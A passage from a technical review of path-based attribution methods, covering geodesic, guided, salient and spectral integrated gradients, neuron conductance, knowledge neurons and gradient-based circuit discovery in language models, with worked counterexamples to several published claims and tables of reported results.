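|∂F/∂x_1 × δ_1 + … + ∂F/∂x_n × δ_n|

This is approximately the absolute change in the output, so the length of a path is the total rise and fall of F along it. For the hiker from earlier, this length is the total metres climbed and descended, not the distance walked.

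Any path on which the output never reverses direction has length |F(x) − F(x')|, and no path can be shorter. There are usually many such paths. For x_1 × x_2 from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the straight line, the curve (t, t²) and both staircases all have length 1, but the score for x_1 ranges from 0 to 1 across these paths, so the metric alone does not determine the scores. The paper acknowledges that geodesics aren't unique where the model is flat, but in this example they aren't unique even where the gradient is large.

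#### Two ways to search for the path

The paper's two algorithms do narrow the choice, because neither uses exactly this metric. For data with few features, the first works as follows:

1. Take a large set of points that covers the region between baseline and input.
2. Link each point to its nearest neighbours.
3. Give each link a cost, which is its ordinary length times the average size of the gradient along it.
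4. Find the cheapest chain of links from baseline to input, and integrate the gradients along it.

The cost in step 3 differs from the length under the metric, though the paper treats them as the same. If F = x_1 − x_2, the straight link from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has length 0 under the metric, because the output stays at 0, but its cost is √2 × √2 = 2. Unlike the metric, the cost counts movement through a steep region even when the output doesn't change, so the chosen path tends to avoid such regions or cross them by a short route.

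The formula printed for the scores also needs a correction. It multiplies the gradients on each link by the feature's total change instead of its change over that link. For F = x_1 and a chain of two equal links, this gives x_1 twice the correct score.

Sample points cannot cover the space of all images, so the second algorithm starts from the straight line and bends it. It minimises an energy that penalises distance from the line and the size of the gradient, with a constant β to set the balance. The printed energy subtracts the gradient term, which would draw the path towards regions with large gradients, but the text describes the term as a penalty. The algorithm uses stochastic variational inference to fit a probability distribution to the possible paths. It gives each node's deviation from the line a normal distribution, then adjusts the means and spreads until low-energy paths become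 likely. The ends can drift during this process, so a further penalty holds the first and last 10 per cent of the path in place. The paper calls the result a heuristic approximation to a geodesic.

#### Half-moons and photographs

In the first experiment, a small network learns to tell apart two interlocking crescents of points. The network's output is nearly flat except at the boundary between the crescents. Some straight lines from the baseline (−0.5, −0.5) run mostly through steep regions, which gives one coordinate a large positive score and the other a large negative one.

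To compare methods, the paper ranks points by the sum of their absolute scores and calculates "purity", the share of the top half that the model assigns to the upper moon. Averaged over the tested noise levels, purity was about 0.89 for the nearest-neighbour path, 0.87 for occlusion, 0.84 for the variational path, 0.81 for the straight line and 0.50 for random scores. But purity doesn't depend on which coordinate gets the credit. A method that gave each coordinate half the change in output would rank the points by that change and should do very well.

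The second experiment uses 100 photographs from the Pascal VOC collection and the ConvNeXt classifier. It averages the masking results over cut-offs from 1 to 65 per cent of the pixels. Higher scores are better in both columns.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Log-odds, sign reversed | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.16 | 0.86 | – |
| Straight line | 0.21 | 1.25 | About 1 second |
| Gradient times input | 0.21 | 1.28 | Under 1 second |
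| Guided | 0.20 | 1.18 | About 5 seconds |
| Geodesic, variational | 0.27 | 1.44 | About 14 minutes |

The improvement is large, but the paper gives no confidence intervals and tests only one classifier on photographs.

One of its examples is a picture of black jets. With a black baseline, the straight-line path gives the jets' black pixels no attribution. The geodesic method gives them some, but only because its path is not monotone and can take a pixel away from black and back. The paper presents this as a correction, but these pixels are the same in the baseline and the input, so their scores depend on the detour. With a grey baseline, black pixels could receive attribution on a monotone path.

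### Can a path prevent cancellation?

The same paper proposes an axiom called no-cancellation completeness:

|A_1| + … + |A_n| = |F(x) − F(x')|

Together with ordinary completeness, this means that no two features can get scores of opposite sign. The paper claims to prove that, under the model's metric, a path satisfies the axiom if and only if it is the geodesic. The main conditions are that F is continuously differentiable, that the path is smooth, and that any points on the path where the gradient is zero are isolated.

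The linear model F = x_1 − x_2, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1), is a counterexample. The features don't interact, so every path gives scores of 2 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 3, but the output changes by only 1. The output rises steadily along the straight line, so the line has length 1, the minimum, and is a geodesic. The gradient is (1, −1) everywhere, so all the theorem's conditions hold, but its conclusion is false.

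The error is a step in the proof which says that a geodesic always runs parallel to the gradient. If it did, each feature's rate of movement would be λ × ∂F/∂x_i for some λ of constant sign, and its contribution would be

λ × (∂F/∂x_i)²

All contributions would then have the same sign, so none could cancel. But movement at right angles to the gradient has zero length under the metric, so a geodesic can include it. In the example, a path parallel to the gradient passes through (1, −1) and (2, −2) and never reaches (2, 1).

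Half the theorem would hold if we assumed that a path parallel to the gradient joins the two points and integrated along it, because nothing cancels on such a path. But this assumption merely excludes the counterexample, along with nearly every other case. If a smooth model's gradient at the baseline isn't zero, only one curve through the baseline follows the gradient, and a typical input won't lie on it. Where such a path exists, integrating along it divides each change in output among the features in proportion to their squared slopes, as Important Direction Gradient Integration does.

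The paper also suggests adding a small amount of ordinary distance to the metric, which makes geodesics better behaved. This doesn't help here because the adjusted metric of a linear model is the same everywhere. The geodesic is therefore the straight line, and the scores are 2 and −1 however small the addition.

The other half of the theorem, that only geodesics avoid cancellation, fails for F = x_1 + x_2. Every path from (0, 0) to (2, 1) gives scores of 2 and 1, which add up to the change in output, even if the path is longer than necessary because it overshoots to (3, 1) and comes back. The proof assumes that a feature with a positive total never makes a negative contribution along the way, but a positive total doesn't imply this. Assuming that the path is parallel to the gradient doesn't fix this half either. With the input at (1, 1), the diagonal is parallel to the gradient, but every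 other path also satisfies the axiom.

The axiom also seems undesirable. In the linear model, 2 and −1 are the coefficients times the values, and few people would want an explanation that omits the fact that x_2 lowered the output. The earlier result in which "love" and "dislike" got scores of opposite sign would also violate the axiom.

Avoiding cancellation is better justified on the half-moons, where the choice of path seems to create most of it. Since the output is flat on both sides of the boundary, a path can go around to a place where it can cross in the direction of the gradient, and the detour adds little cancellation. But a path with long flat stretches doesn't meet the theorem's condition on the gradient, so the theorem cannot explain this success.

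### Aiming for a few large scores

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods*, choose a path by the attributions it produces. Under their concentration principle, the preferred path is the one whose scores have the greatest variance. Since completeness fixes the total, this favours a few large scores over many moderate ones. For example, scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would be preferred to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. They justify the principle by the clarity of the resulting pictures.

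Without a restriction on the paths, the principle has no solution for some functions. As shown earlier, laps around the unit square can make the scores for x_1 × x_2 arbitrarily large, so the variance has no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by considering only paths that change a fixed number of pixels at a time from their old values to their new ones.

The principle can also conflict with symmetry. For x_1 × x_2, it ranks either staircase, with scores of 0 and 1, above an equal split, although swapping the two features leaves the function unchanged. In the earlier review, it would give all the credit to either "superb" or "wonderful".

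Even with the restriction, there are too many orders to try them all. Salient Manipulation Path therefore builds one greedily:

1. Multiply the slope in each remaining pixel by the change that pixel still has to make.
2. Move the pixels with the largest products to their final values.
3. Add each pixel's contribution to its score, and repeat.

To justify choosing pixels separately, Zhang and colleagues model the running total of the scores as Brownian motion, a random walk with independent steps. When there are many steps, fixing their total makes any two of them only slightly correlated. In a real model, though, a feature's contribution can depend on which features have already moved. Take F = x_1 × x_2 + x_2 on a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The slopes at (0, 0) are 0 and 1, so the search moves x_2 first and both scores are 1, which gives the lowest possible variance. The guided method moves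 x_1 first, which gives scores of 0 and 2.

An improved version limits the size of each step, so that the path sum comes closer to satisfying completeness, and averages the current gradient with earlier ones to avoid short-sighted choices. On 100 ImageNet images with the ResNet-50 classifier, it lowered the deletion score from the straight line's 0.197 to 0.145 and raised the insertion score from 0.725 to 1.116.

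These results combine two searches, one that starts from the input and removes pixels and one that starts from a baseline and adds them. Zhang and colleagues also report each search separately, without the averaging of gradients:

| Search | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Removing pixels only | 0.108 | 0.659 |
| Adding pixels only | 0.199 | 1.330 |
| Both, with scores added | 0.159 | 1.056 |

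Each search does very well on the test that resembles it and slightly worse than the straight line on the other. This suggests that much of the improvement comes from the match between search and test, the same advantage that leave-one-out has in masking tests. The two searches also use different baselines (a black image and a blurred one), so the combined scores don't add up to the change from either baseline.

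### What is lost when the path depends on F

Path methods satisfy linearity only if they use the same path for every model. Suppose we add G = 2x_1 to F = x_1 × x_2 + x_2, again from (0, 0) to (1, 1). G gives scores of 2 and 0 on any path. But the slopes of F + G at the baseline are 2 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, so both greedy rules reverse their order:

| Method | Scores for F | Scores for G | Linearity requires | Scores for F + G |
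|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided | 0 and 2 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 3 and 1 |
| Salient Manipulation, adding features | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 | 3 and 1 | 2 and 2 |

Adding G, which doesn't contain x_2, halves x_2's score under the first method and doubles it under the second. With a fixed path, adding G could not change x_2's score.

These methods also fall outside the theorems that characterise path methods, because those theorems require that F not affect the choice of path. Zhang and colleagues cite Friedman's theorem in support of path methods, but it assumes linearity, which their search doesn't preserve.

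The loss of linearity matters most when users compare labels. With a fixed path, a word's score for the difference between two logits equals the difference between its scores for each logit. With an adaptive path, the two logits and their difference may each have their own path, so a word can appear to favour one label just because the paths differ. Using the same path for both labels restores the equality, but someone must choose which label determines the path.

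#### Implementation invariance survives, with exceptions

Kapishnikov and colleagues say that their method gives identical scores for two networks that compute the same function. This is true in exact arithmetic wherever the function is differentiable. The two networks have the same gradient at the baseline, so the method takes the same first step for both, and likewise for every later step. The same reasoning applies to the geodesic and salient methods, provided that any random choices are the same.

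Implementation invariance can fail at kinks, where the computed slopes depend on how a programmer wrote the network. On a fixed path this affects only the scores, but on an adaptive path it can also change the route. Near-ties between slopes can also make the route sensitive to tiny differences. Under the guided rule, x_1 × x_2 + 0.001x_2 gives scores of 0 and 1.001, while x_1 × x_2 + 0.001x_1 gives 1.001 and 0. Rounding errors differ between implementations, and a small one could cause a similar switch. A rule that used the activations of a hidden layer would not guarantee invariance, because two networks can compute the same function with different hidden layers.

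### Following the structure of the data

Most of the remaining methods choose the path without using F, so they keep linearity. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image as the baseline and sharpens it step by step. Kim and colleagues find that the method's scores concentrate on the outlines of objects, which they attribute to the strong contrast there.

Manifold Integrated Gradients is designed to keep every point on the path realistic. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs them from those codes. The path is a geodesic under a metric derived from the autoencoder's decoder. As *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* points out, every classifier trained on the same data can share this path, but the method requires retraining the classifier on reconstructed images. It therefore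 explains a somewhat different classifier from the original. Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients combines realistic paths with the guided method's choice of features, so the path depends on F again.

#### Adding the strongest patterns first

Spectral Integrated Gradients, which Kim and colleagues introduce, subtracts the baseline from the image and treats the result as a matrix for each colour channel. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength σ_i. The strongest patterns usually capture broad shapes and the weakest capture fine texture and noise. The path adds the patterns in order of strength. Pattern i starts to appear at

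s_i = (1 − ω) × (1 − σ_i/σ_1)

and is complete at s_i + ω, where σ_1 is the greatest strength. With the default ω = 0.4, the strongest pattern appears between t = 0 and t = 0.4, one half as strong between 0.3 and 0.7, and the weakest between about 0.6 and 1. Setting ω = 1 gives the straight line.

For any number k, the k strongest patterns approximate the difference matrix as well as any k such patterns can. Kim and colleagues note that this result concerns the quality of the picture and doesn't show that the scores are faithful to the model.

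They also say that the method keeps all the guarantees of integrated gradients, which is too strong. Take a picture of four pixels with a black baseline:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom | 1 | 0 |

With only the strongest pattern in place, the values are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1.17 | 0.72 |
| Bottom | 0.72 | 0.45 |

The bottom right pixel is black in both the baseline and the input, but it brightens to 0.45 before returning to black, so it can get a non-zero score. Both top pixels go from 0 to 1 but aren't equal along the way. If the model multiplies them and the patterns appear strictly one after the other, the left pixel scores 0.28 and the right one 0.72, which violates the symmetry axiom. Kim and colleagues prove a different kind of symmetry, which is that if rotating or reflecting an image never changes the model's output, the scores rotate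 or reflect with the image.

#### Results and the role of the baseline

The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score on ImageNet for three classifiers, from Kim and colleagues' experiments. Higher is better.

| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| IG2 | 0.182 | 0.305 | 0.257 |
| Salient Manipulation | 0.288 | 0.281 | 0.309 |
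| Manifold | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 |
| Blur | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

The spectral path came first in seven of the nine settings, which include two further datasets, one of pets and one of flowers. It took only 16 per cent longer to compute than the straight line. The manifold path did about as well as the straight line, but its search for a geodesic ran for only two iterations, so it may not have moved far from its starting path.

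Part of the difference comes from the black baseline. When Kim and colleagues tried other baselines with ResNet18 on 500 images, the straight line improved from 0.156 with black to 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image. The spectral path fell from 0.345 to 0.325 and 0.314, so its lead with the blurred baseline was only 0.010. The straight line from a blurred image came close to the blur method's 0.312, so most of that method's success may come from where its path starts. Changing the baseline from padding to the mask token had a similar effect on text.

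Showing broad shapes first doesn't explain all of the spectral path's success either. Averaged over the nine settings, the spectral path scored 0.405. A path that added the image's frequencies from low to high scored 0.273, slightly below the straight line's 0.288. The spectral path's score also depends on ω. For ResNet18 on photographs of pets, raising ω from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered the score from 0.518 to 0.363. Kim and colleagues attribute this drop to the path becoming more like the straight line, but the straight line scored higher, at 0.379. A small change in the schedule should not have so large an effect, so something else may have changed too.

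### From pixels to embeddings

Kim and colleagues also ran a small test on text, with 500 examples per setting. They stacked each text's token embeddings as the rows of a matrix and applied the same decomposition. The table again shows the insertion score minus the deletion score.

| Method | SST2, DistilBERT | SST2, BERT | IMDB, BERT | IMDB, BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.272 | 0.268 | 0.228 | 0.162 |
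| Blur | 0.229 | 0.237 | 0.168 | 0.155 |
| Spectral, ω = 0.4 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.155 | 0.171 |
| Spectral, ω = 0.9 | 0.271 | 0.269 | 0.223 | 0.164 |

The blur path did worse than the straight line in all four settings, and the spectral path with its default ω did worse in three. With ω = 0.9, the spectral path almost coincides with the straight line, so its results were nearly the same, as expected. On BERT-large, gradient times input did better than all of these paths, with a score of 0.195. Kim and colleagues conclude that the strongest patterns in a matrix of embeddings don't generally carry the broad meaning of a text, and they recommend the method mainly for images.

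The guided and salient methods have a different problem in language models, because they select individual features, which are coordinates of embeddings. Partway along the path, a word could have half its coordinates at their input values and the other half still at the baseline. Rotating the embeddings and undoing the rotation inside the model would also change which coordinates have small slopes, so the path and the word scores could change. Rotation doesn't affect the quantities the geodesic method minimizes, because it preserves both distances and the size of the gradient. The geodesic paper suggests using the variational version for embeddings but tests it only on images and the half-moons. Avoiding steep gradients also doesn't ensure that the path stays near real words.

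Selecting whole words instead of coordinates would solve the rotation problem. But if the rule moved one word at a time to its final value, the path would be a staircase over words, and the rule would use gradients only to choose the order.

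## Path sums over activations inside language models

So far, we have divided the output among parts of the input, such as words and pixels. The same integral can divide it among activations, the numbers that a hidden layer computes from the input and that later layers turn into the output. Integrating along a path from one set of activations to another gives each neuron a score. We can also score attention heads, which pass information between tokens, or the connections between such components.

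### How a straight line bends inside the network

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, asked how much of the credit from integrated gradients flows through a given neuron y. By the chain rule, the slope of F in an input feature is a sum with one term for each neuron in the layer. They keep only the term for y and add up over the input features. The result is the neuron's conductance:

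C_y = Σ (x_i − x_i') × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × ∂y/∂x_i dα, summed over all input features i

All the slopes are those at point α on the straight line from x' to x.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that this is a path integral in disguise. On the straight line, x_i − x_i' is the rate at which feature i changes. Moving the sum inside the integral gives ∂F/∂y times the sum of each feature's rate of change times ∂y/∂x_i. By the chain rule, that sum is the rate at which y itself changes, so

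C_y = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × dy/dα dα

This is the general path formula, applied to the path that the layer's activations follow as the input moves along a straight line. The input's line and the network determine this activation path, which is usually curved.

Suppose the input is a single number x, which goes from 0 to 1, and the hidden layer has two neurons, y_1 = x and y_2 = x². Let F = y_1 × y_2. The activations follow the curve (t, t²), so the conductances of y_1 and y_2 are 1/3 and 2/3, the same scores found earlier for that curve.

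A neuron's activation can also reverse direction along the hidden path. This can't happen in the first layer of a ReLU network, because each neuron's total input changes at a constant rate along the line and ReLU never decreases as its argument increases. If y_2 = 4x(1 − x) in the example, it is 0 at both ends of the line and 1 halfway. The conductances are then 2/3 for y_1 and −2/3 for y_2, even though y_2 has the same activation at the baseline and the input.

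Conductances satisfy completeness for any layer through which all the information passes. The neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers don't meet this condition, because the model adds each layer's result to a running total, the residual stream, which also carries information past the neurons. For example, if F = x + y with y = x², then F rises by 2 as x goes from 0 to 1, but the conductance of y is 1.

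To compute conductance, Shrikumar and colleagues multiply the gradient at each node along the path by the change in the neuron's activation since the previous node, then add up the products. This needs only activations and ordinary gradients, while the original computation needed extra gradient operations and scaled badly. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies the method to a language model that ranks documents for a search query.

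#### Conductance against a single gradient

Conductance avoids saturation in the same way as integrated gradients, but early tests didn't always favour it over a single gradient. Dhamdhere and colleagues switched off important filters (groups of related neurons) in an image classifier, one at a time, using 100 photographs. The drop in output correlated at 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with gradient times activation. They point out that switching off one filter is much like taking a gradient, so the test favours gradient times activation.

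Conductance did better than gradient times activation at finding filters that are useful for a whole class of images. Small classifiers were trained on each method's top-ranked filters, and their accuracy was averaged over four sets of labels. With five filters, accuracy was 69 per cent for conductance and 57 per cent for gradient times activation. With 20 filters, the accuracies were closer, at 88 and 84 per cent.

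Using a path instead of a single gradient made almost no difference on handwritten digits. Shrikumar and colleagues reset a tenth of a layer's neurons to their baseline activations and compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the first layer tested, the average error was 457.9 with 10 nodes, 458.5 with 100 nodes and 457.3 with a single gradient. They warn against generalising from this result. The earlier tests on the same kind of images had also suggested that saturation was uncommon for them.

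### Moving the input or moving the activation

A user can also hold the input fixed and change the activations directly. The endpoints may be the same as for conductance, but the path between them is different. In the example with y_1 = x and y_2 = x², all the methods below compare the activations (0, 0) with (1, 1).

| What moves | y_1 | y_2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input, in a straight line | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
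| Both activations together, in a straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| One activation, with the other held at 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the first row, y_2 gets more credit because it lags behind y_1 as the input moves. The second row's path does not depend on how the network computes the two activations, and it passes through (1/2, 1/2), which no input produces. In the third row, each score is the effect of resetting one neuron to 0, so the row is leave-one-out for neurons and counts the interaction twice.

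If the path moves the input, the model computes all the activations from the same input, but that input may be a blend of embeddings that matches no text. Moving an activation instead keeps the input as real text but may put the later layers in a state that no text would cause.

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) used the second approach to look for neurons that express particular facts. They gave BERT prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and took F to be the probability of the correct answer. The features are the feed-forward neurons at the position of the blank. A neuron's activation moves in a straight line from 0 to its actual value, while the prompt stays the same. The path sum uses 20 nodes.

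They then narrow down the neurons for each fact:

1. For each of several differently worded prompts, keep the neurons that score more than 20 per cent of the highest score.
2. Keep only those that a large share of the prompts have in common, starting from 70 per cent.
3. Adjust that share until an average of two to five neurons per fact remain.

The search left 4.13 neurons per fact. Setting them to 0 reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. When Dai and colleagues instead chose neurons by the size of their activations, setting them to 0 lowered the probability by 1.5 per cent, and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.3 per cent.

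The formula as written moves one neuron at a time, so a neuron's exact score doesn't depend on the path, as in Sequential Integrated Gradients. The score is the drop in probability when that neuron goes to 0. The test that sets neurons to 0 therefore repeats the operation that defines the score. Doubling the activations is a more independent test, because the path never goes beyond their actual values. Neither test compares the 20-node sum with a single gradient, so the results don't show how much summing along the path contributed.

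The reported running time also suggests that the software did not move each neuron separately. This version of BERT has 12 layers with 3,072 such neurons each, so moving them one at a time would take about 737,000 gradients per prompt. Dai and colleagues report 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, which is far too short for that many gradients. The software probably moved many neurons together, perhaps a whole layer at a time. The scores would then divide the effect of the whole group among its neurons, as in the second row of the table, and would again depend on the path.

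### Scoring the connections in a circuit

A circuit is a small part of a model's network of components that can reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. To find one, researchers compare a clean prompt, such as "The keys on the cabinet", with a corrupted one, such as "The key on the cabinet". Activation patching replaces what one component passes to another with its value from the corrupted prompt and records the effect on the output. Each connection needs a separate run, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections.

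Edge attribution patching estimates all these effects from one gradient. It multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input, measured on the clean prompt. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found an R² of only 0.27 between the estimates and the true effects, and the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. For one badly overestimated connection, the output levelled off as the activation moved towards its corrupted value, so the slope at the clean value was steeper than the average slope along the path. If the output is saturated at the clean value, the estimate is near zero even for a connection that matters.

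Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replaced the single gradient with an average along a path. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), works as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record the change in each component's output.
2. Draw a straight line from the corrupted prompt's embeddings to the clean prompt's embeddings. The prompts must have the same number of tokens.
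3. Compute the gradients at five equally spaced nodes, the last of which is the clean prompt.
4. Average each connection's five gradients and multiply the average by the change from step 1.

EAP-IG and conductance both use a path in the input, but they compute different scores. Conductance multiplies the gradient at each point on the path by the activation's change there, while EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the activation's total change. In the example with y_1 = x and y_2 = x², both activations change by 1 and the average gradients are 1/3 and 1/2. As the number of nodes grows, the EAP-IG scores therefore approach 1/3 and 1/2, which add up to 5/6 instead of 1.

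These scores also differ from the effects of patching, which are both 1 in the example. The single gradient predicts those effects exactly, because F is linear in each neuron when the other stays fixed. Averaging along the input line therefore doesn't always give a better estimate than one gradient, although it helps where the clean prompt is saturated.

Papers differ on whether the method follows a line between inputs or between activations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) and *Beyond Patching* (2026) describe a line between the two inputs, as Hanna and colleagues do. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a line between two activations. The baseline can also differ. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a study of editing a model's knowledge, the formula for the one-gradient method multiplies the gradient by the activation itself, without subtracting its corrupted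 value.

#### What the path added

Hanna and colleagues tested the circuits on six tasks with GPT-2 small. For each circuit, they kept the connections inside it and gave all the others their corrupted activations. A faithfulness score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the whole model on the clean prompt, and 0 means it does no better than the whole model on the corrupted one.

The EAP-IG circuits matched or beat those from the single gradient on every task. The advantage was about 0.1 for small circuits when the model had to complete a range of years, and at least 0.2 when it had to name the country of a given capital. On subject-verb agreement, the single-gradient circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 connections, partly because the method underestimated the importance of the connection from the embeddings to the first feed-forward layer. EAP-IG also did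 better on two larger models, with 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters, wherever the methods clearly differed.

EAP-IG improved on the single gradient mainly in picking out the 50 or so most important connections. Its estimates always correlated more strongly with the true patching effects, at above 0.8 on every task, but the single gradient ranked the full list of connections better. In a task where the model must work out which of two people receives an object, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they scored the difference between two logits, while circuits based on patching quickly passed 0.8.

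Averaging gradients over the blended prompts also avoids a problem with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which researchers often use to measure the effect of patching. This divergence is 0 when two probability distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The divergence from the clean output is therefore at its minimum on the clean prompt, so the gradient there is zero and the one-gradient method gives every connection a score of 0. The blended prompts have non-zero gradients.

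#### Where extra nodes stopped helping

Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 nodes on three of the tasks. Two nodes were too few for the task about years, but all the larger numbers they tried gave similarly faithful circuits. They chose five to leave a margin. They suggest that a good circuit may not need an accurate integral, and that the clean and corrupted prompts are probably much closer together than a photograph and a black image.

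An even simpler method did nearly as well. It averages the gradients on only the clean and corrupted prompts, which is the trapezoid rule with a single step. EAP-IG with five nodes beat it only on subject-verb agreement, and EAP-IG with two nodes, the clean prompt and the midpoint, did worse than both. So on most of these tasks, much of the benefit came from adding a gradient at the corrupted prompt, which the usual nodes leave out. The simpler method also avoids blended embeddings, because it computes gradients only on real prompts.

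### Sparse feature circuits

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so Marks and colleagues built circuits from sparse features instead. A separate network learns these features as directions in a layer's activations, and only a few are active at once. Hanna and colleagues describe the method as interpolating activations along the straight line between a component's outputs on the corrupted and clean prompts.

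The method can move features in parallel only if none of them feeds into another, so it handles one group at a time: the embeddings, then each block of attention heads, each feed-forward layer, and the residual stream after each feed-forward layer. A 12-layer model has 37 such groups. With five nodes, the method computes 185 gradients per prompt, compared with five for EAP-IG. This is still much faster than removing thousands of features one by one.

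Hanna and colleagues applied this kind of path to ordinary connections and, on their tasks, found circuits about as faithful as those from EAP-IG, which is faster. They didn't test this kind of path on sparse features.

They also tested a shortcut from the AutoCircuit library, which moves all components at once. Halfway along, it replaces each component's current output with the average of that output and the corrupted one. A later component's current output already reflects the changes to earlier ones, so the corruption compounds from layer to layer. EAP-IG gave better circuits on five of the six tasks.

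### A path that follows the model's gradients

EAP-GP uses a path that depends on the model, much as IG2 does for images. Zhang and colleagues examined one connection in GPT-2 with five nodes on the straight line and found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths. They argue that these flat stretches make the scores unreliable, and they build a path to avoid them:

1. Start at the activation from the clean prompt.
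2. Measure the squared difference between the model's current output and its output with the corrupted activation.
3. Move the activation in the direction that reduces this difference fastest, by a step of length 1.
4. Repeat for a chosen number of steps, average the gradients at the nodes and multiply by the total change in the activation.

The argument against flat stretches is weak for an exact integral, because the output doesn't change along them and they should add nothing. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from 0 to 2, the straight line gave the correct score of 1 although half of it is flat. If all the nodes were outside the flat half, the score would be 2.

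The printed rule also doesn't ensure that the path reaches the corrupted activation. Suppose the output equals the activation, which has to go from 0 to 0.5 in steps of length 1. The first step takes it to 1 and the next takes it back to 0, so it never reaches 0.5. Even when a path reaches the corrupted activation, multiplying the average gradient by the total change gives the path integral only if the path is straight and its nodes are evenly spaced.

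The scores may still rank connections well. In tests on six datasets and three sizes of GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues report that EAP-GP improved faithfulness by up to 17.7 per cent over earlier gradient methods for circuits of the same size. This result concerns which connections the method chooses rather than how much credit it gives each one.

### Scaling attention scores from zero

In all these methods, each node costs at least one run of the model. Nodes are almost free when a formula gives the gradient, as it does for the softmax function inside an attention head. For each token, the head computes a score for every token it can attend to, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

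p_j = e^(z_j) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_d))

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) ask which earlier components make a head attend to a particular token s. The head scores each of the d available tokens, and z_j is the score of token j after the usual scaling. The paper first splits these scores into contributions. Contribution i adds c_ij to the score of token j, and summing c_ij over i gives z_j.

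The path multiplies all the scores by t, which goes from 0 to 1. At t = 0 every score is 0, so the head attends equally to all d tokens. At t = 1 the scores have their true values. Raising z_s increases p_s at the rate p_s × (1 − p_s), and raising the score of another token j lowers it at the rate p_s × p_j. Multiplying these slopes by the contributions gives

A_i = ∫₀¹ p_s(t) × [c_is − (c_i1 × p_1(t) + … + c_id × p_d(t))] dt

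The bracket is what contribution i adds to the score of s, minus the weighted average of what it adds to each token's score. A contribution that raises every score equally therefore has A_i = 0. By completeness, the A_i add up to the attention weight on s minus 1/d.

In this example, three tokens have true scores of 4, 3 and 0. The first, s, has an attention weight of 0.721. The table splits these scores into three contributions and compares the path integral with a single gradient at the true scores.

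| Contribution to the three scores | Path integral | Single gradient | Drop in weight if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −4) | 0.205 | 0.038 | 0.299 |
| (0, −1, 0) | 0.183 | 0.191 | 0.226 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.388 | 0.230 | – |

The first contribution suppresses the third token so strongly that the token gets almost no attention, and small changes to its score have little effect. The single gradient therefore ranks the first contribution far below the second, although removing the first has the larger effect. The path starts where all three tokens still get appreciable attention, and its sum ranks the two contributions correctly.

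Franco and colleagues approximate the integral with a 64-step trapezoid rule, which gives the path scores in this example to within 0.00001. Each step involves only arithmetic on one row of scores, so the whole trace needs a single forward pass of the model and no corrupted prompt.

They then remove contributions in order of their scores until the attention weight falls below a threshold. They don't recompute the scores after each removal, although softmax makes the effect of each removal depend on the others. In the example, removing the second contribution lowers the weight by 0.226 if the first is still present, but by only 0.089 if the first has already been removed.

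The resulting circuits were much smaller than those from an earlier version of the method, which replaced softmax with a linear approximation. For the task with two people and an object, the average number of connections fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. The new version also defines the contributions more finely, so the reduction can't be attributed to the path integral alone.

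## Testing whether one path explains better than another

A smaller circuit or a cleaner heat map is easier to read, but its scores may not reflect what the model computed. Researchers usually compare paths by removing the top-ranked features. A few recent studies instead use models or data for which the right answer is known.

### Faithful, plausible and clean

An attribution's faithfulness to what the model computes is separate from its plausibility to people. Suppose a classifier has learned to call a review positive whenever it mentions a certain actor. A faithful attribution gives the actor's name a high score, which looks wrong to a reader. An attribution that highlights "superb" is unfaithful, but people would rank it highly because it matches what they expect.

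The same problem arises in genetics, where one could check whether the top-ranked variants are already known to affect the disease. Niwarthana and colleagues report this overlap but decline to treat it as validation. The catalogue of known variants comes from studies that test one variant at a time and assume that effects add up. Their model seems to use interactions, so a faithful method could disagree with the catalogue.

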